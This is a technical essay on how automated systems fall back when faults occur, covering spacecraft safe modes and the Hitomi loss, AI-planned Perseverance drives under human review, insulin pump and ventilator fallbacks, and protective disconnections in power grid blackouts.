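Mars is on average 225 million km from Earth, according to *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory). A radio signal covers that distance in 12.5 minutes. Pluto was 3 billion miles (4.8 billion km) away when a spacecraft first visited it, according to PBS's *New Horizons Hits Speed Bump, Resumes Stride* (2015), so a signal took about 4.5 hours.

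| Spacecraft | Signal time, one way | Shortest time from a fault to a reply |
|---|---|---|
| At Mars, average distance | 12.5 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Cassini, arriving at Saturn in 2004 | 84 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| New Horizons, near Pluto in 2015 | 4.5 hours | 9 hours |
| Voyager 1, in July 2011 | 16.2 hours | 32.4 hours |

Suppose a Mars orbiter draws 500 watts and its battery stores 1,000 watt-hours. If a fault sets it tumbling and turns its solar panels away from the Sun, the battery runs out in two hours and the heaters stop. If the orbiter carries 50 kg of hydrazine fuel at 20 °C and the fuel loses heat at 50 watts, the fuel starts to freeze about 15 hours later, and thin fuel pipes freeze much sooner. With frozen fuel, the orbiter can't use its thrusters to turn its antenna back to Earth.

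Two hours is enough time for a report and a reply, which take 25 minutes, but only if somebody is listening. Ground stations serve many missions, and planners may assume one contact every three days. The fault could then go unnoticed until long after the battery had run down.

Other faults develop even faster. Morgan (2011), in *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight*, gives the example of a valve on Cassini that fails to close while the fuel tanks are being pressurised. The pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first abnormal reading arrived on Earth. JPL automates the response to faults that can't wait for people, and leaves diagnosis and the return to normal operations to engineers on the ground.

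### Inside a safe mode

The details differ between spacecraft, but a typical safe mode runs like this:

1. Software compares a reading, such as a temperature or voltage, with a preset limit. The reading usually has to stay beyond the limit for several checks in a row, so that a momentary glitch doesn't trigger anything.
2. The computer cancels the stored sequence of commands and switches off the science instruments and other non-essential equipment.
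3. The spacecraft turns its solar panels towards the Sun and takes up an orientation in which no part gets too hot or too cold. Essential heaters stay on.
4. It points an antenna at Earth or switches to a low-gain antenna, which covers a wide angle and doesn't need accurate pointing.
5. It waits for instructions.

A low-gain antenna transmits data slowly. In safe mode, Cassini sent 5 bits a second, so a 1,000-character message would take nearly half an hour.

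This routine needs a working computer, so a complete loss of power would stop it too. Many spacecraft therefore have separate protection in the power system. NASA's *Fault Protection* describes how the hardware detects a falling voltage and disconnects non-essential equipment by itself, which keeps the critical computer memories powered.

A broken receiver is harder to detect, because silence from Earth may only mean that nobody has sent anything. Cassini had a countdown timer that restarted with every command it received. If the timer ran out after several days, the software responded as if the radio had failed. It started the safe mode and waited 15 hours for a command. If none came, it switched radio components to their spares one at a time, pausing five to seven hours after each switch so that engineers could try to make contact. After nearly six days it changed to the backup computer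 and began again, and it would have continued until a command got through.

### What lets a spacecraft wait

Safe modes work because spacecraft need little and their surroundings are predictable. Engineers can calculate years ahead where the Sun and Earth will be. A spacecraft coasting between planets or in a high orbit has no traffic to avoid and stays on its path without an engine or a pilot. Unlike an aircraft circling on autopilot, which uses up its fuel, a spacecraft can recharge with its panels facing the Sun.

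A spacecraft can wait safely for help only for a limited time. Cassini's designers required it to remain safe for two weeks without help. That was enough during the seven-year flight to Saturn. Once there, however, the spacecraft had to correct its course three times on each orbit, and a long recovery could have made it miss its planned route among the moons. Engineers therefore added a step that switched to the main antenna an hour after the safe mode began, raising the data rate from 5 to 1,896 bits a second. In September 2007, about two days before one of the mission's biggest manoeuvres, a cosmic ray tripped the switch that powered Cassini's radio amplifier. Controllers had to work fast to restore the spacecraft to normal operation, according to The Planetary Society's *Update on Cassini's safing situation*.

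Spacecraft with electric engines have less room for interruptions because they may thrust for weeks or months at a time, and a safe mode turns the engine off. Mission planners can allow for this by choosing a route that the spacecraft can still complete after an interruption. *Initial Guess Generation for Low-Thrust Trajectory Design with Robustness to Missed-Thrust-Events* (2025) presents a method for finding such routes. In its example, about 90 percent of the interrupted flights have only one interruption.

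### How often spacecraft use it

In 2018 Travis Imken and colleagues at JPL compiled 240 safe-mode events from 21 interplanetary spacecraft, beginning with Galileo, launched in 1989. *Exploration of Safing Event Models for Interplanetary Spacecraft* (Pujari, Imken and Lightsey, 2019) fitted statistical distributions to these data. On average, a spacecraft entered safe mode every 245 days and took 56 hours to recover, so it spent about 1 percent of its time recovering.

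The gaps between events and the recovery times both vary widely around their averages. According to the fitted distribution, half of the gaps are shorter than five months. About 95 percent of recoveries take two days on average, but the other 5 percent take around nine. When Pujari and colleagues simulated a six-year Mars mission, 0.3 percent of runs lost more than 80 days in total.

These figures treat all 21 spacecraft as alike and leave out events that triggered others. Nearly every mission also has at least one event with an incomplete recovery record. The data measure how long recoveries took, which is good enough for planning how much time to set aside, but they can't show how often a safe mode fails to save the spacecraft.

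Safe mode often has mundane causes. Cassini entered it six times between its launch in 1997 and late 2010. Operators' mistakes in the command sequence caused two of the entries, and cosmic rays caused two more. The other two came from an oversensitive software setting and a misalignment between two star sensors.

### New Horizons: recovered before Earth noticed

On 4 July 2015, ten days before New Horizons was due to fly past Pluto, its main computer was overloaded by compressing science data and receiving the flyby commands at the same time. The spacecraft switched to its backup computer, entered safe mode and started transmitting again.

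Controllers lost the signal at 1:54 p.m. Eastern time and regained it at 3:15 p.m., according to NASA. Signals took 4.5 hours to arrive, so the spacecraft had resumed transmitting about three hours before anyone on Earth knew it had stopped, and no command could have reached it in time to help.

According to I-Connect007's *NASA's New Horizons on Track for Pluto Flyby*, the recovery took three days and the spacecraft missed 30 observations, less than 1 percent of the science planned for 4 to 16 July. The team had no similar combination of tasks planned before the flyby. If a three-day recovery had begun on the day of the flyby, the spacecraft would have missed most of the observations it had travelled nine and a half years to make.

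### Manoeuvres that must not stop

To enter orbit around Saturn in 2004, Cassini had to fire its engine for 96 minutes. If a safe mode had stopped the burn early and waited for instructions, the spacecraft could have flown past the planet undamaged. A signal reporting a fault in the first minute would have reached Earth with 12 minutes of the burn left, and a reply would have arrived more than an hour after the burn was due to end.

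For such moments, engineers write a *critical sequence*, which the spacecraft must complete despite faults. They disable responses that would interrupt it and, where possible, replace them with responses that keep it going. They also try to make faults less likely. The *Cassini Saturn Orbit Insertion Timeline* (2004) shows that Cassini did as little as possible for the eight days before the burn. During the burn, it sent only a plain carrier signal. Controllers could tell from small changes in the signal's frequency whether the engine was still slowing the spacecraft, as Spaceflight Now explains, but they could not intervene.

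Deciding in advance which faults to ignore is risky. Before launch, Cassini's designers left out pressure protection for this burn because they judged that excess pressure in the fuel tanks was extremely improbable, relying on a check of the system planned for 30 days before the burn. A month after launch, a pressure regulator turned out to leak about 1,000 times faster than the worst rate expected, which made that check impossible.

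The team had more than six years to find another way. They programmed Cassini to open a helium valve 70 seconds before the burn and close it once the tanks reached the right pressure. If the valve stuck or the regulator failed, new software would switch to a spare while the burn continued. The change made the fail-safe design fail-operational for the length of the manoeuvre, though no fault occurred.

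The descent through the Martian atmosphere takes about seven minutes, and a lander that stopped to wait for instructions would hit the ground. An engineer on the Perseverance mission told Digital Trends that the spacecraft carries out the whole landing itself and "we don't touch it at all".

### Hitomi: a safe mode that destroyed the satellite

Hitomi was a Japanese X-ray telescope that cost $273 million, according to Scientific American's *What Killed Japan's Hitomi X-Ray Satellite?*. It broke apart in Earth orbit on 26 March 2016, less than six weeks after launch. JAXA's *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), by the Japanese space agency, reconstructs what happened, partly by simulation:

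1. After a planned turn, the star tracker, a camera that measures orientation from the stars, briefly dropped out. This left the software with a wrong correction for the gyroscope. The satellite was still, but the software calculated that it was rotating at 21.7 degrees an hour.
2. To cancel this rotation, the software changed the speed of the *reaction wheels*, heavy wheels that turn a satellite one way by spinning the other way. Hitomi then really did begin to rotate.
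3. The star tracker came back within minutes. By then its correct reading differed from the software's estimate by more than 1 degree, and the software was set to reject such readings.
4. Magnets that should have relieved the wheels of their momentum depended on the same wrong estimate. After about six hours the wheels reached their limit, and Hitomi switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.
5. The thrusters should have stopped the rotation, and the satellite should then have searched for the Sun and turned its panels towards it. Instead, wrong settings made the thrusters spin it faster until the solar panels and an extended boom broke off.

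Before the safe mode started, Hitomi was turning so slowly that a full rotation would have taken more than 16 hours. In about half an hour, the safe mode sped it up to about 150 degrees a second, or one rotation every 2.4 seconds, the rate at which JAXA calculated that the panels would break.

The team had updated the settings on 28 February because the newly extended boom had changed the satellite's balance. An operator at a support company had to convert some negative numbers to positive ones before entering them in a software tool, and was doing this for the first time, without a manual. A colleague was supposed to test the result in a simulator, but the request was unclear and the test did not happen. JAXA sent the settings without checking whether they had been tested.

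The error had no effect for almost four weeks because the wheels controlled the satellite and only the fallback used these settings. A plant's shut-off valve can also stick unnoticed, but technicians can test it every year. Firing Hitomi's thrusters just to test them would have used fuel and interrupted observations, so the simulator was the best chance to find the error.

Hitomi also switched too late, and to the wrong fallback. It had a Sun sensor that did not depend on the faulty estimate, but the designers did not use it to trigger a safe mode because its reliable field of view was narrower than the range of angles in normal use, which might have caused needless interruptions. JAXA suggests that a wider sensor could have triggered a different safe mode as soon as the Sun was more than 30 degrees from its expected position. That mode would have used the wheels and reset the wrong estimate,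 and the thrusters would never have fired. Each needless safe mode would lose about two days of observing time, but a telescope with a planned life of three years could have tolerated several.

Hitomi's designers had left some monitoring to people on the ground. Data from three passes over ground stations that morning showed the wrong orientation, and data from two of those passes also showed reduced power. JAXA found that the procedures for this monitoring had not been communicated well enough. The signal delay was negligible at an altitude of 575 km, but each pass lasted only 10 to 13 minutes.

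### AI-planned drives on Mars

According to NASA, the Perseverance rover completed the first AI-planned drives on another world on 8 and 10 December 2025. To plan them, Claude, a general-purpose model made by Anthropic, studied images and height maps made from orbit, identified hazards such as boulders and sand traps, and proposed a route as a series of waypoints.

Engineers at JPL made minor edits to the plan and checked more than 500,000 variables in a simulated copy of the rover before sending the commands, according to Particle.news' *NASA Confirms Perseverance's First AI-Planned Drives on Mars*. The rover drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 metres on the second, using its own navigation software between waypoints. The title of ScienceAlert's *NASA Rover Drove Across Mars Without Human Control For Two Days* overstates the AI's role, because people had approved the route and Claude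 had finished its work before the rover moved.

Claude had no part in the rover's response to faults during the drives. That response is also simpler for a rover than for an orbiter, because a rover on firm ground can stand still in safe mode at almost any point in a drive. When another Mars rover, Curiosity, entered safe mode in July 2016, it stopped most activities, kept itself in working order and followed a preset routine for restoring contact, according to R&D World's *Cleanroom Snapshot* (2016).

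An AI planner fits easily into this arrangement because a safe mode cancels the stored plan regardless of who wrote it. JPL already had to assume that plans could be wrong, as two of Cassini's six safe modes show. The upload that destroyed Hitomi instead changed the fallback itself. An AI that writes driving plans should therefore not be able to change fault limits, thruster settings or anything else that the safe mode uses. If it helps prepare such changes, someone has to run the simulator test that Hitomi's team missed.

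Critical sequences need more caution, because a faulty command from an AI could ruin the manoeuvre while the usual safe mode is suspended. The AI could suggest a sequence months ahead for engineers to test thoroughly on the ground. But if it could change the sequence during the burn, the spacecraft would need a second controller able to finish the manoeuvre without the AI.

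## Insulin pumps and ventilators: falling back from automatic control

Patients who depend on an insulin pump or ventilator still need treatment after its controller halts, and the amount they need changes with food, fever and the course of the illness. The device therefore cannot simply stop and wait, as a spacecraft in safe mode can for days because it needs little more than sunlight and warmth. Medical devices usually fall back instead to a simpler version of the same treatment, such as a fixed dose chosen in advance.

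### The insulin loop

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use glucose. Too much insulin can lower blood glucose enough to cause unconsciousness. If they get too little, glucose rises and the body burns fat instead, which releases acids called ketones. A dangerous build-up of ketones, called *ketoacidosis*, can be fatal.

An automated insulin system consists of a glucose sensor just under the skin, an algorithm, and a pump. The pump delivers a small continuous supply of insulin, the *basal* rate, and larger doses for meals. The algorithm adjusts the supply as glucose changes. In one such system, the Omnipod 5, the algorithm makes a new decision every five minutes, according to the sensor maker Abbott.

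Insulin pumps deliver only rapid-acting insulin, so users have no long-acting reserve. If delivery stops, ketones can develop within 4 to 6 hours, according to the review *Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children and Adolescents; Diagnostic and Therapeutic Pitfalls*.

### Insulin after a stop

Loop, an open-source system that patients set up themselves, uses a published curve for how strongly a dose acts after t hours:

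effect ∝ t × (1 − t/6) × e^(−t/1.7)

The effect of an insulin dose peaks after 75 minutes and ends after six hours. Adding up the effect over time gives the percentage of the dose that has yet to act. The same percentages apply to the basal effect that remains after a pump stops, because that effect comes from many small earlier doses that are still acting.

| Time since the dose, or since the pump stopped | Share remaining |
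|---|---|
| 1 hour | 78% |
| 2 hours | 45% |
| 3 hours | 21% |
| 4 hours | 7% |
| 6 hours | 0% |

Suppose a pump has delivered 4 units of insulin that a person did not need. The person notices an hour later, with glucose at 130 mg/dL, and stops the pump. Each unit lowers this person's glucose by 40 mg/dL, and the basal rate is 1 unit an hour. Over the next two hours, another 2.3 units of the mistaken dose take effect, while stopping the pump removes only about 0.5 units of basal effect. The net 1.8 units lower glucose to about 58 mg/dL, well below the usual lower limit of 70, even though the pump is off, and the person needs sugar, which the pump cannot deliver.

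If the pump then stays off, the danger changes from too much insulin to too little. Four hours after the stop, only 7 percent of the basal insulin's effect remains, which is consistent with when ketones appear.

A stop can therefore be safe if it ends automatically after a set time. *Severe Hypoglycemia*, a 2020 review, describes pumps that suspend basal insulin for up to two hours when the sensor detects low glucose and the user ignores the alarm, then resume the programmed rate. On Loop's curve, the basal effect in a full two-hour suspension reaches its lowest point, just under 40 percent of its usual level, about half an hour after the pump restarts.

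Restarting is slow for the same reason. *Diabetes and technology*, a clinical update, recommends that hospital staff start another form of insulin within an hour of stopping a pump. When they restart the pump, they should keep an intravenous infusion running for 60 minutes and check that glucose and ketones are not rising. The check matters because, after an hour, the pump's basal supply has reached only about 22 percent of its full effect.

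A restarted pump may also fail to deliver insulin. *Relapse of diabetic ketoacidosis secondary to insulin pump malfunction* (Baird, 2009) describes a 14-year-old who went back on a pump after treatment for ketoacidosis. An hour later, nurses replaced outdated insulin in the pump. Five hours after that, the patient's ketones were rising again, although one of the usual blood measures of ketoacidosis was still normal. The doctors suspected the pump had failed. The UK hospital guidelines *Using technology to support diabetes care in hospital* advise every pump user to keep insulin pens for such an emergency.

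### When the sensor goes silent

Glucose sensors often lose contact with the pump, for instance because the wearer's body blocks the radio signal or a new sensor is warming up. The algorithm then has no current glucose reading, and manufacturers have chosen different responses.

| System | Response to missing readings | How the state ends |
|---|---|---|
| Omnipod 5 | After 20 minutes, gives no more than the preprogrammed basal rate | A valid reading restores full automatic control |
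| MiniMed 780G | Gives basal insulin based on past deliveries | Automatic mode may stop after four hours |
| MiniMed 770G, an older model | Gives a "Safe Basal" rate | Automatic mode stops after 90 minutes |

The Omnipod figures come from a copy of a regulatory summary hosted by Innolitics. The phone app shows "Limited" while the restriction lasts, according to the manufacturer, Insulet. MiniMed's *Returning to SmartGuard feature* explains that the 780G's home screen shows what the user has to do to return to automatic mode, such as entering a blood glucose reading. The 770G also leaves automatic mode after a high-glucose alert, according to Medtronic's *Exiting SmartGuard Auto Mode*. If an alarm resets the 770G, the user has to turn automatic mode back on and wait through a five-hour warm-up.

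Research systems have used similar rules. In the trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, the pump returns to its preprogrammed rate within 30 minutes of losing sensor readings, to limit both under- and overdelivery. Half an hour is short compared with the six hours that insulin acts, so one wrong decision made before the readings stopped cannot add much insulin.

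The preprogrammed rate is set by a person, who may get it wrong. *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies* warns that a badly set rate can leave a user with persistently high or low glucose after a system failure. A user whose algorithm has corrected the rate every five minutes for a year may not know that it is wrong. Like the thruster settings on Hitomi, the Japanese satellite, the rate matters only when the main controller is no longer working. Users could test it by running the pump in manual mode for a day with the sensor on.

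Hospitals have a better fallback because staff can measure glucose with blood tests when a sensor fails. In *Feasibility of automated insulin delivery guided by continuous glucose monitoring*, a trial in which ten premature babies received automated insulin, the longest loss of sensor signal was 3.5 hours. During that time, the algorithm kept running on hourly blood tests.

### How often people leave automatic mode

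In *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*, participants spent more than 94 percent of the time in automatic mode and left it an average of 1.2 times a week. Adolescents left it more often than adults, 1.6 times a week compared with 1.1. About a quarter of the exits happened at night. At that rate, a user would leave automatic mode about 62 times a year, including about 16 times at night.

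Users caused about 0.3 exits a week by turning automatic mode off. Another 0.5 a week occurred when Safe Basal timed out because a sensor had expired or needed calibration.

Participants' glucose was in the target range for 82 more minutes a day than in the run-in period before the main trial. If their glucose outside automatic mode was no better than in the run-in, leaving that mode reduced their time in range by only about 5 minutes a day. This is an average, and one bad night could matter more than many short daytime exits. Nobody developed ketoacidosis in more than 20,229 participant-days, or about 55 years of use. This is reassuring, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could still be as high as one case every 18 years of use.

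Home-built systems seem to drop out of automatic control more. In *A Real-World Prospective Study of the Safety and Effectiveness of the Loop*, Loop adjusted the median user's basal rate at least 83 percent of the time. The true figure could be higher, because the data did not show what the system was doing the rest of the time. Connection problems made up 27 percent of the issues users reported.

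### Wrong readings that look right

All these fallbacks start when data are missing. They do not start when a sensor sends a plausible number that is wrong.

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced that some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus glucose sensors could read falsely low. The company had found the fault in internal testing and said it had fixed the manufacturing problem. A person who trusts such a reading may eat sugar or skip insulin when their glucose is already high. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published the company's count of 736 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault as of 14 November. FOX 4 (2026) reported that the number of injuries had risen to 860 by 7 January 2026. HealthDay's *Millions of Abbott Glucose Sensors Recalled After Faulty Readings Linked to Deaths* reports that the problem affected about 3 million sensors. About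 60 of the injuries known by then had happened in the United States, and none of those was fatal.

FDA describes harm from decisions that people make using the readings, and the counts do not separate out injured people who used an automated system. But the Libre 3 also works with one, the mylife Loop, so the same fault could affect a pump directly. Suppose true glucose is 180 mg/dL and the sensor reads 105 too low. The algorithm keeps receiving readings of 75 on schedule. The safety rules in *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of 6-month day-and-night automated closed-loop insulin*, another trial protocol, stop insulin delivery at 77 mg/dL or below. The rule is meant to protect the user from low glucose, but here it withholds insulin from someone who needs it. If the false reading persists, the basal effect is down to 7 percent after four hours.

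An error of that size has occurred in an automated system. *Automated Insulin Delivery with Remote Real-Time Continuous Glucose Monitoring for Hospitalized Patients* reports one participant whose sensor read 75 to 175 mg/dL lower than two consecutive finger-prick tests. The hospital had scheduled the tests, so staff could discover the fault without first suspecting one.

The two trial protocols also rely on finger-prick tests. The earlier one, for the 3-month trial, has users recalibrate the sensor if it reads more than 54 mg/dL above the blood test, an error that could cause an insulin overdose. It doesn't call for recalibration when the sensor reads too low. The later protocol has users recalibrate if the sensor is off by more than that amount in either direction. Many current sensors need no routine calibration, which spares users the finger-pricks but removes the only independent measurement.

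### Ventilators

A ventilator pushes air, usually with added oxygen, into the lungs of a patient who cannot breathe well enough alone. Clinicians set the size and rate of the breaths and the oxygen concentration. Most ventilators control only these outputs. In *physiological closed-loop ventilation*, the machine also measures something in the patient, such as the blood oxygen level, and adjusts its settings to keep that measurement on target.

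Oxygen control is the more mature application. A clip on the skin estimates how much oxygen the blood carries, and the controller adjusts the oxygen in the air the patient breathes. *The dawn of physiological closed-loop ventilation* (von Platen, Pomprapa and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies going back to 1975, many in newborn babies. In every comparison, the automatic system kept patients at the oxygen target for at least as much of the time as manual control did. Three systems had reached the market by 2020. But the studies in babies had only 7 to 14 participants each, and time on target does not show whether more babies survived or avoided lung damage.

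Automatic control of carbon dioxide, which the patient has to breathe out, began in the 1950s with an iron lung, but every system in the review was still a proof of concept, partly because of the sensors. One controller, tested on dogs, made the animals' blood chemistry swing back and forth because its sensor responded too slowly. Sensors placed in blood vessels did not stay on the market, so most designs measure exhaled air. Air exhaled from diseased lungs can contain much less carbon dioxide than the blood does. A controller that relies on it may give the sickest patients too little air while its reading is on target, much as a falsely low glucose reading causes an insulin pump to withhold insulin.

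A controller designed only to reach a gas target can also injure the lungs with large or forceful breaths. Many modern systems therefore limit volume and pressure regardless of what the algorithm calculates.

### Backup breaths and held settings

Many patients on ventilators still start their own breaths, and the machine assists. One mode, proportional assist ventilation, amplifies the patient's effort. If the patient stops breathing, there is no effort to amplify, so the assistance stops too. Ventilators therefore usually have *apnoea backup*. After a pause in breathing, typically of about 20 seconds, the machine sounds an alarm and gives breaths at settings the clinician entered in advance. This fallback is robust because it needs only a timer and a way to detect breaths.

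Choosing a fallback setting is harder when a closed loop loses its blood-oxygen sensor. Suppose the controller has raised a premature baby's oxygen from 30 to 60 percent during a dip, and then the sensor comes off. Holding 60 percent until someone comes may give the baby too much oxygen, which can damage its eyes. Returning to the clinician's 30 percent is right if the dip was brief, but gives too little oxygen if the baby's lungs have deteriorated. The average setting over the past several minutes would depend less on when the sensor failed, but it also goes out of date.

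A held setting can become unsafe even if it was ideal when automatic control stopped. Suppose a ventilator applies a fixed pressure that delivers 500 mL per breath. About 150 mL of each breath stays in the windpipe and other airways, so 350 mL reaches the parts of the lungs that exchange gas. If pneumonia then stiffens the lungs and the same pressure delivers only 300 mL, just 150 mL reaches them. At the same breathing rate, the carbon dioxide in the blood climbs towards 350/150, or 2.3 times its former level. A ventilator that holds the volume at 500 mL avoids this, but it needs about two-thirds more pressure, which can damage the lungs.

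Von Platen and colleagues point out that a ventilator on manual settings cannot respond to changes in the patient's condition unless a clinician is there to adjust it. Reverting to manual settings is therefore a reasonable fallback in an intensive care unit, where someone can arrive within minutes, but a much weaker one at home.

### What the rules require

*Medical electrical equipment* (IEC 60601-1-10, 2007) is the general standard for physiologic closed-loop controllers, including those that use neural networks. It defines a *fallback mode* as the mode or state the system enters when the controller "stops operating due to detection of a fault". By this definition, an undetected fault, such as a falsely low sensor reading, doesn't trigger a fallback mode. The standard has other measures for that case. According to the medical-device consultancy Johner Institute's overview, *Closed-loop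 systems*, manufacturers have to analyse foreseeable disturbances, keep logs and, where necessary, limit what the device can deliver. The standard doesn't apply to most ventilators, because a separate ventilator standard mostly doesn't classify them as physiologic closed loops. IEC is preparing a second edition.

FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) is more specific about users, though it is not binding. It says a fallback should not interfere with a user who takes over the treatment. If the fallback depends on the user, the manufacturer should allow for reaction time and verify that users can do what the design requires of them. Evidence of that kind was missing for the pilots of Air France 447.

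The FDA gives the example of a drug pump whose sensor comes off. The pump can continue at a predetermined level while it notifies the user. It should show how much drug it has given, the history of vital signs, why it left automatic control and how to fix the problem. Before automatic control resumes, it should have the user enter what they gave by hand in the meantime, because otherwise the algorithm could repeat a dose that is still acting. For the same reason, the FDA suggests limits on the total dose that include any part the body has "not yet responded to".

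The guidance also warns that a working loop can hide a patient's decline. If the lungs get worse, an oxygen controller may raise the delivered oxygen from 30 to 90 percent while the blood oxygen reading stays normal, so the patient monitor doesn't sound an alarm. If the loop then fails, staff take over a patient who is far sicker than they thought and has almost no margin left. FDA therefore recommends that the device display current and past delivery and warn staff when it has been at its maximum for longer than expected.

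Under the guidance, manufacturers that use machine learning should describe the model and its training data, and discuss their test plans with the agency. The guidance has no separate fallback rules for learned controllers. This gap is small as long as the fallback is a fixed rate that doesn't depend on a model.

Insulin algorithms also face binding rules. FDA's *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) sets *special controls*, conditions that every device of this type must meet. Manufacturers must show that treatment stays safe when communication breaks off and when it returns. The controller must keep operating safely if it receives data outside the specified bounds, and it must record its commands, alarms and lost connections. The rules set no time limit on operating without a reading, so one product can continue for 20 minutes and another for four hours.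 The requirement on out-of-bounds data also would not catch a false reading of 75 mg/dL, which is within any sensible bounds. The rules guard against such a reading mainly by requiring the sensor to meet its own performance specifications, and a manufacturing fault can cause a sensor to fall short of them.

### How readily to fall back

If a device leaves automatic mode whenever something might be wrong, its users tire of responding to alarms, pricking their fingers and sometimes getting up at night, and some will turn automation off for good. But an error has more time to cause harm if the device rarely leaves automatic mode. Suppose the fallback rate is 0.3 units an hour too high. In 90 minutes the pump delivers 0.45 extra units of insulin, which lowers glucose by 18 mg/dL for the person in the earlier example. In four hours it delivers 1.2 extra units, which lowers glucose by 48 mg/dL,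 enough to turn a normal reading into a low one.

When automatic mode ends after 90 minutes, the pump switches to the user's preset rate, which may be just as wrong as the automatic one. Correcting the error takes a new measurement, from a sensor or from a person who is awake. Setting the time limit is therefore mainly a decision about when to disturb someone.

It makes sense to decide when to sound the alarm separately from when to limit the algorithm. A device can restrict itself to a cautious rate within 20 or 30 minutes, without an alarm, and return to full control when readings resume. Most short signal losses would then not disturb the user. The alarm should come later, after a delay that depends on the risk. A user whose glucose was steady at 150 mg/dL, with little insulin still to act, can sleep for a while longer, but one whose last reading was 90 and falling, with 3 units still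 to act, needs waking at once.

Neither timer helps when the sensor gives a wrong reading with no sign of a fault. To catch such errors, the device needs an occasional blood test even when nothing seems wrong, particularly when the algorithm has withheld insulin for hours and the reading still hasn't risen. Requesting a test only in such cases would interrupt users much less often than routine calibration did.

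## Power grids: when generators that protect themselves deepen a blackout

An insulin pump that falls back to a preset rate affects one person, but when a power station disconnects to protect itself, the other stations on the grid have to supply its share of the power. If they are near their limits, they may disconnect too, which can leave millions of people without electricity even if no station is damaged.

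### Balance from second to second

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so generators have to produce as much power as customers use at every moment. Most large generators spin in step with the grid's alternating current, which completes 50 cycles a second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. When a station fails, the missing power comes at first from the energy of motion in the remaining machines. They slow down, and the frequency falls at the rate

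f₀ × ΔP / (2E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the missing power and E is the kinetic energy stored in the spinning machines. The 2 is there because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so slowing a machine by 1 percent releases about 2 percent of its energy.

If a 50 Hz grid with 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy loses 1.5 GW of generation, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 150) = 0.25 Hz per second. It would reach 49 Hz in four seconds if nothing else happened. Normally, reserve generators and batteries raise their output within seconds and stop the fall.

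Solar panels, batteries and most modern wind turbines feed the grid through *inverters*, electronics that produce alternating current without a heavy machine spinning in step with the grid. As these sources replace conventional power stations, E usually shrinks and the frequency changes faster.

### Disconnecting to avoid damage

Protective relays disconnect a generator when its voltage, current or frequency leaves set limits. The long blades of a steam turbine can vibrate destructively at the wrong speed. Excessive voltage can break down insulation, and it can destroy an inverter's semiconductors in a fraction of a second.

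Disconnecting is fail-safe for the generator, but it worsens the shortage that triggered it. Suppose the falling frequency in the example causes stations producing another 1.5 GW to disconnect, and their machines held 10 of the 150 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy. The grid is now 3 GW short and has 140 gigawatt-seconds left, so the frequency falls at 0.54 Hz per second, more than twice as fast as before.

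The last defence is automatic *load shedding*, in which relays at substations disconnect blocks of customers as the frequency falls. In continental Europe, they disconnect the first block at 49 Hz and the last at 48 Hz, by which point nearly half of all demand is off. If the example grid serves 30 GW and each block is 5 percent of that, disconnecting two blocks makes up for the missing 3 GW and leaves 90 percent of demand supplied.

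Each relay measures the frequency locally, so load shedding works even if the control room has lost contact with the substations. But it can be too slow when the frequency falls quickly. If a relay and its circuit breaker need 0.2 seconds, the frequency in the example drops another 0.1 Hz before a step takes effect. If the frequency were falling at 6 Hz per second, it would drop 1.2 Hz in that time, past every remaining step. Rooftop solar panels are also a problem, because disconnecting a sunny suburb may remove more generation than demand.

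### Three settings that misjudged the grid

Protection can also disconnect equipment that was in no danger. Three incidents each had a different fault of this kind.

| Incident | What the protection did | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| South Australia, September 2016 | Wind turbines counted voltage dips and cut their output after a preset number | They could have withstood more dips |
| Blue Cut fire, California, August 2016 | Solar inverters measured a frequency below 57 Hz and disconnected | The true frequency had barely changed |
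| Great Britain, August 2019 | Small generators disconnected because the frequency was changing quickly | They were still connected to the main grid |

In South Australia, a storm damaged transmission lines and caused a series of voltage dips within two minutes. The grid operator did not know that wind turbines were set to reduce their output after a certain number of dips. Wind farms cut 456 MW in a few seconds, and the line that imported power from the neighbouring state overloaded and disconnected. The frequency then fell at about 6 Hz per second, too fast for load shedding to stop the collapse, and the whole state lost power.

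During the Blue Cut fire, faults on transmission lines briefly distorted the shape of the alternating current. Some inverters miscalculated the frequency because they measured it almost instantly from this distorted signal. These errors caused about 700 MW of the nearly 1,200 MW loss of solar power. A delay of a few seconds would have let the signal recover.

The British generators had relays meant to detect when a local network had broken away from the main grid. One common setting was a frequency change of 0.125 Hz per second, half the rate in the worked example, so losing a single large station could trigger them. Lightning struck a line, and a wind farm and a gas-fired station disconnected for other reasons. The small generators added to the loss, and at 48.8 Hz load shedding disconnected about 1.1 million customers. Their power was back within an hour, but some trains had shut themselves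 down because of the low frequency and could not move until a technician reached them.

### The Iberian blackout: too much voltage

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost all power. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the lost demand at 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal. The *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, calls this Europe's first blackout driven by high voltage.

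Frequency is nearly the same across a grid, but voltage varies from place to place and depends largely on *reactive power*. Reactive power flows back and forth between the source and the electric and magnetic fields around equipment, without doing useful work. Equipment that produces it raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage.

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power, which is measured in megavars. A 400 kV line 100 kilometres long might produce 65 megavars however much electricity it carries, but the amount it absorbs grows with the square of the power flowing through it. At 1,000 MW, it absorbs about 188 megavars, so it draws a net 123 from the grid. At 200 MW, it absorbs only 8, so it adds 57 megavars to the grid and pushes the voltage up. Something else must therefore absorb the surplus from lightly loaded lines.

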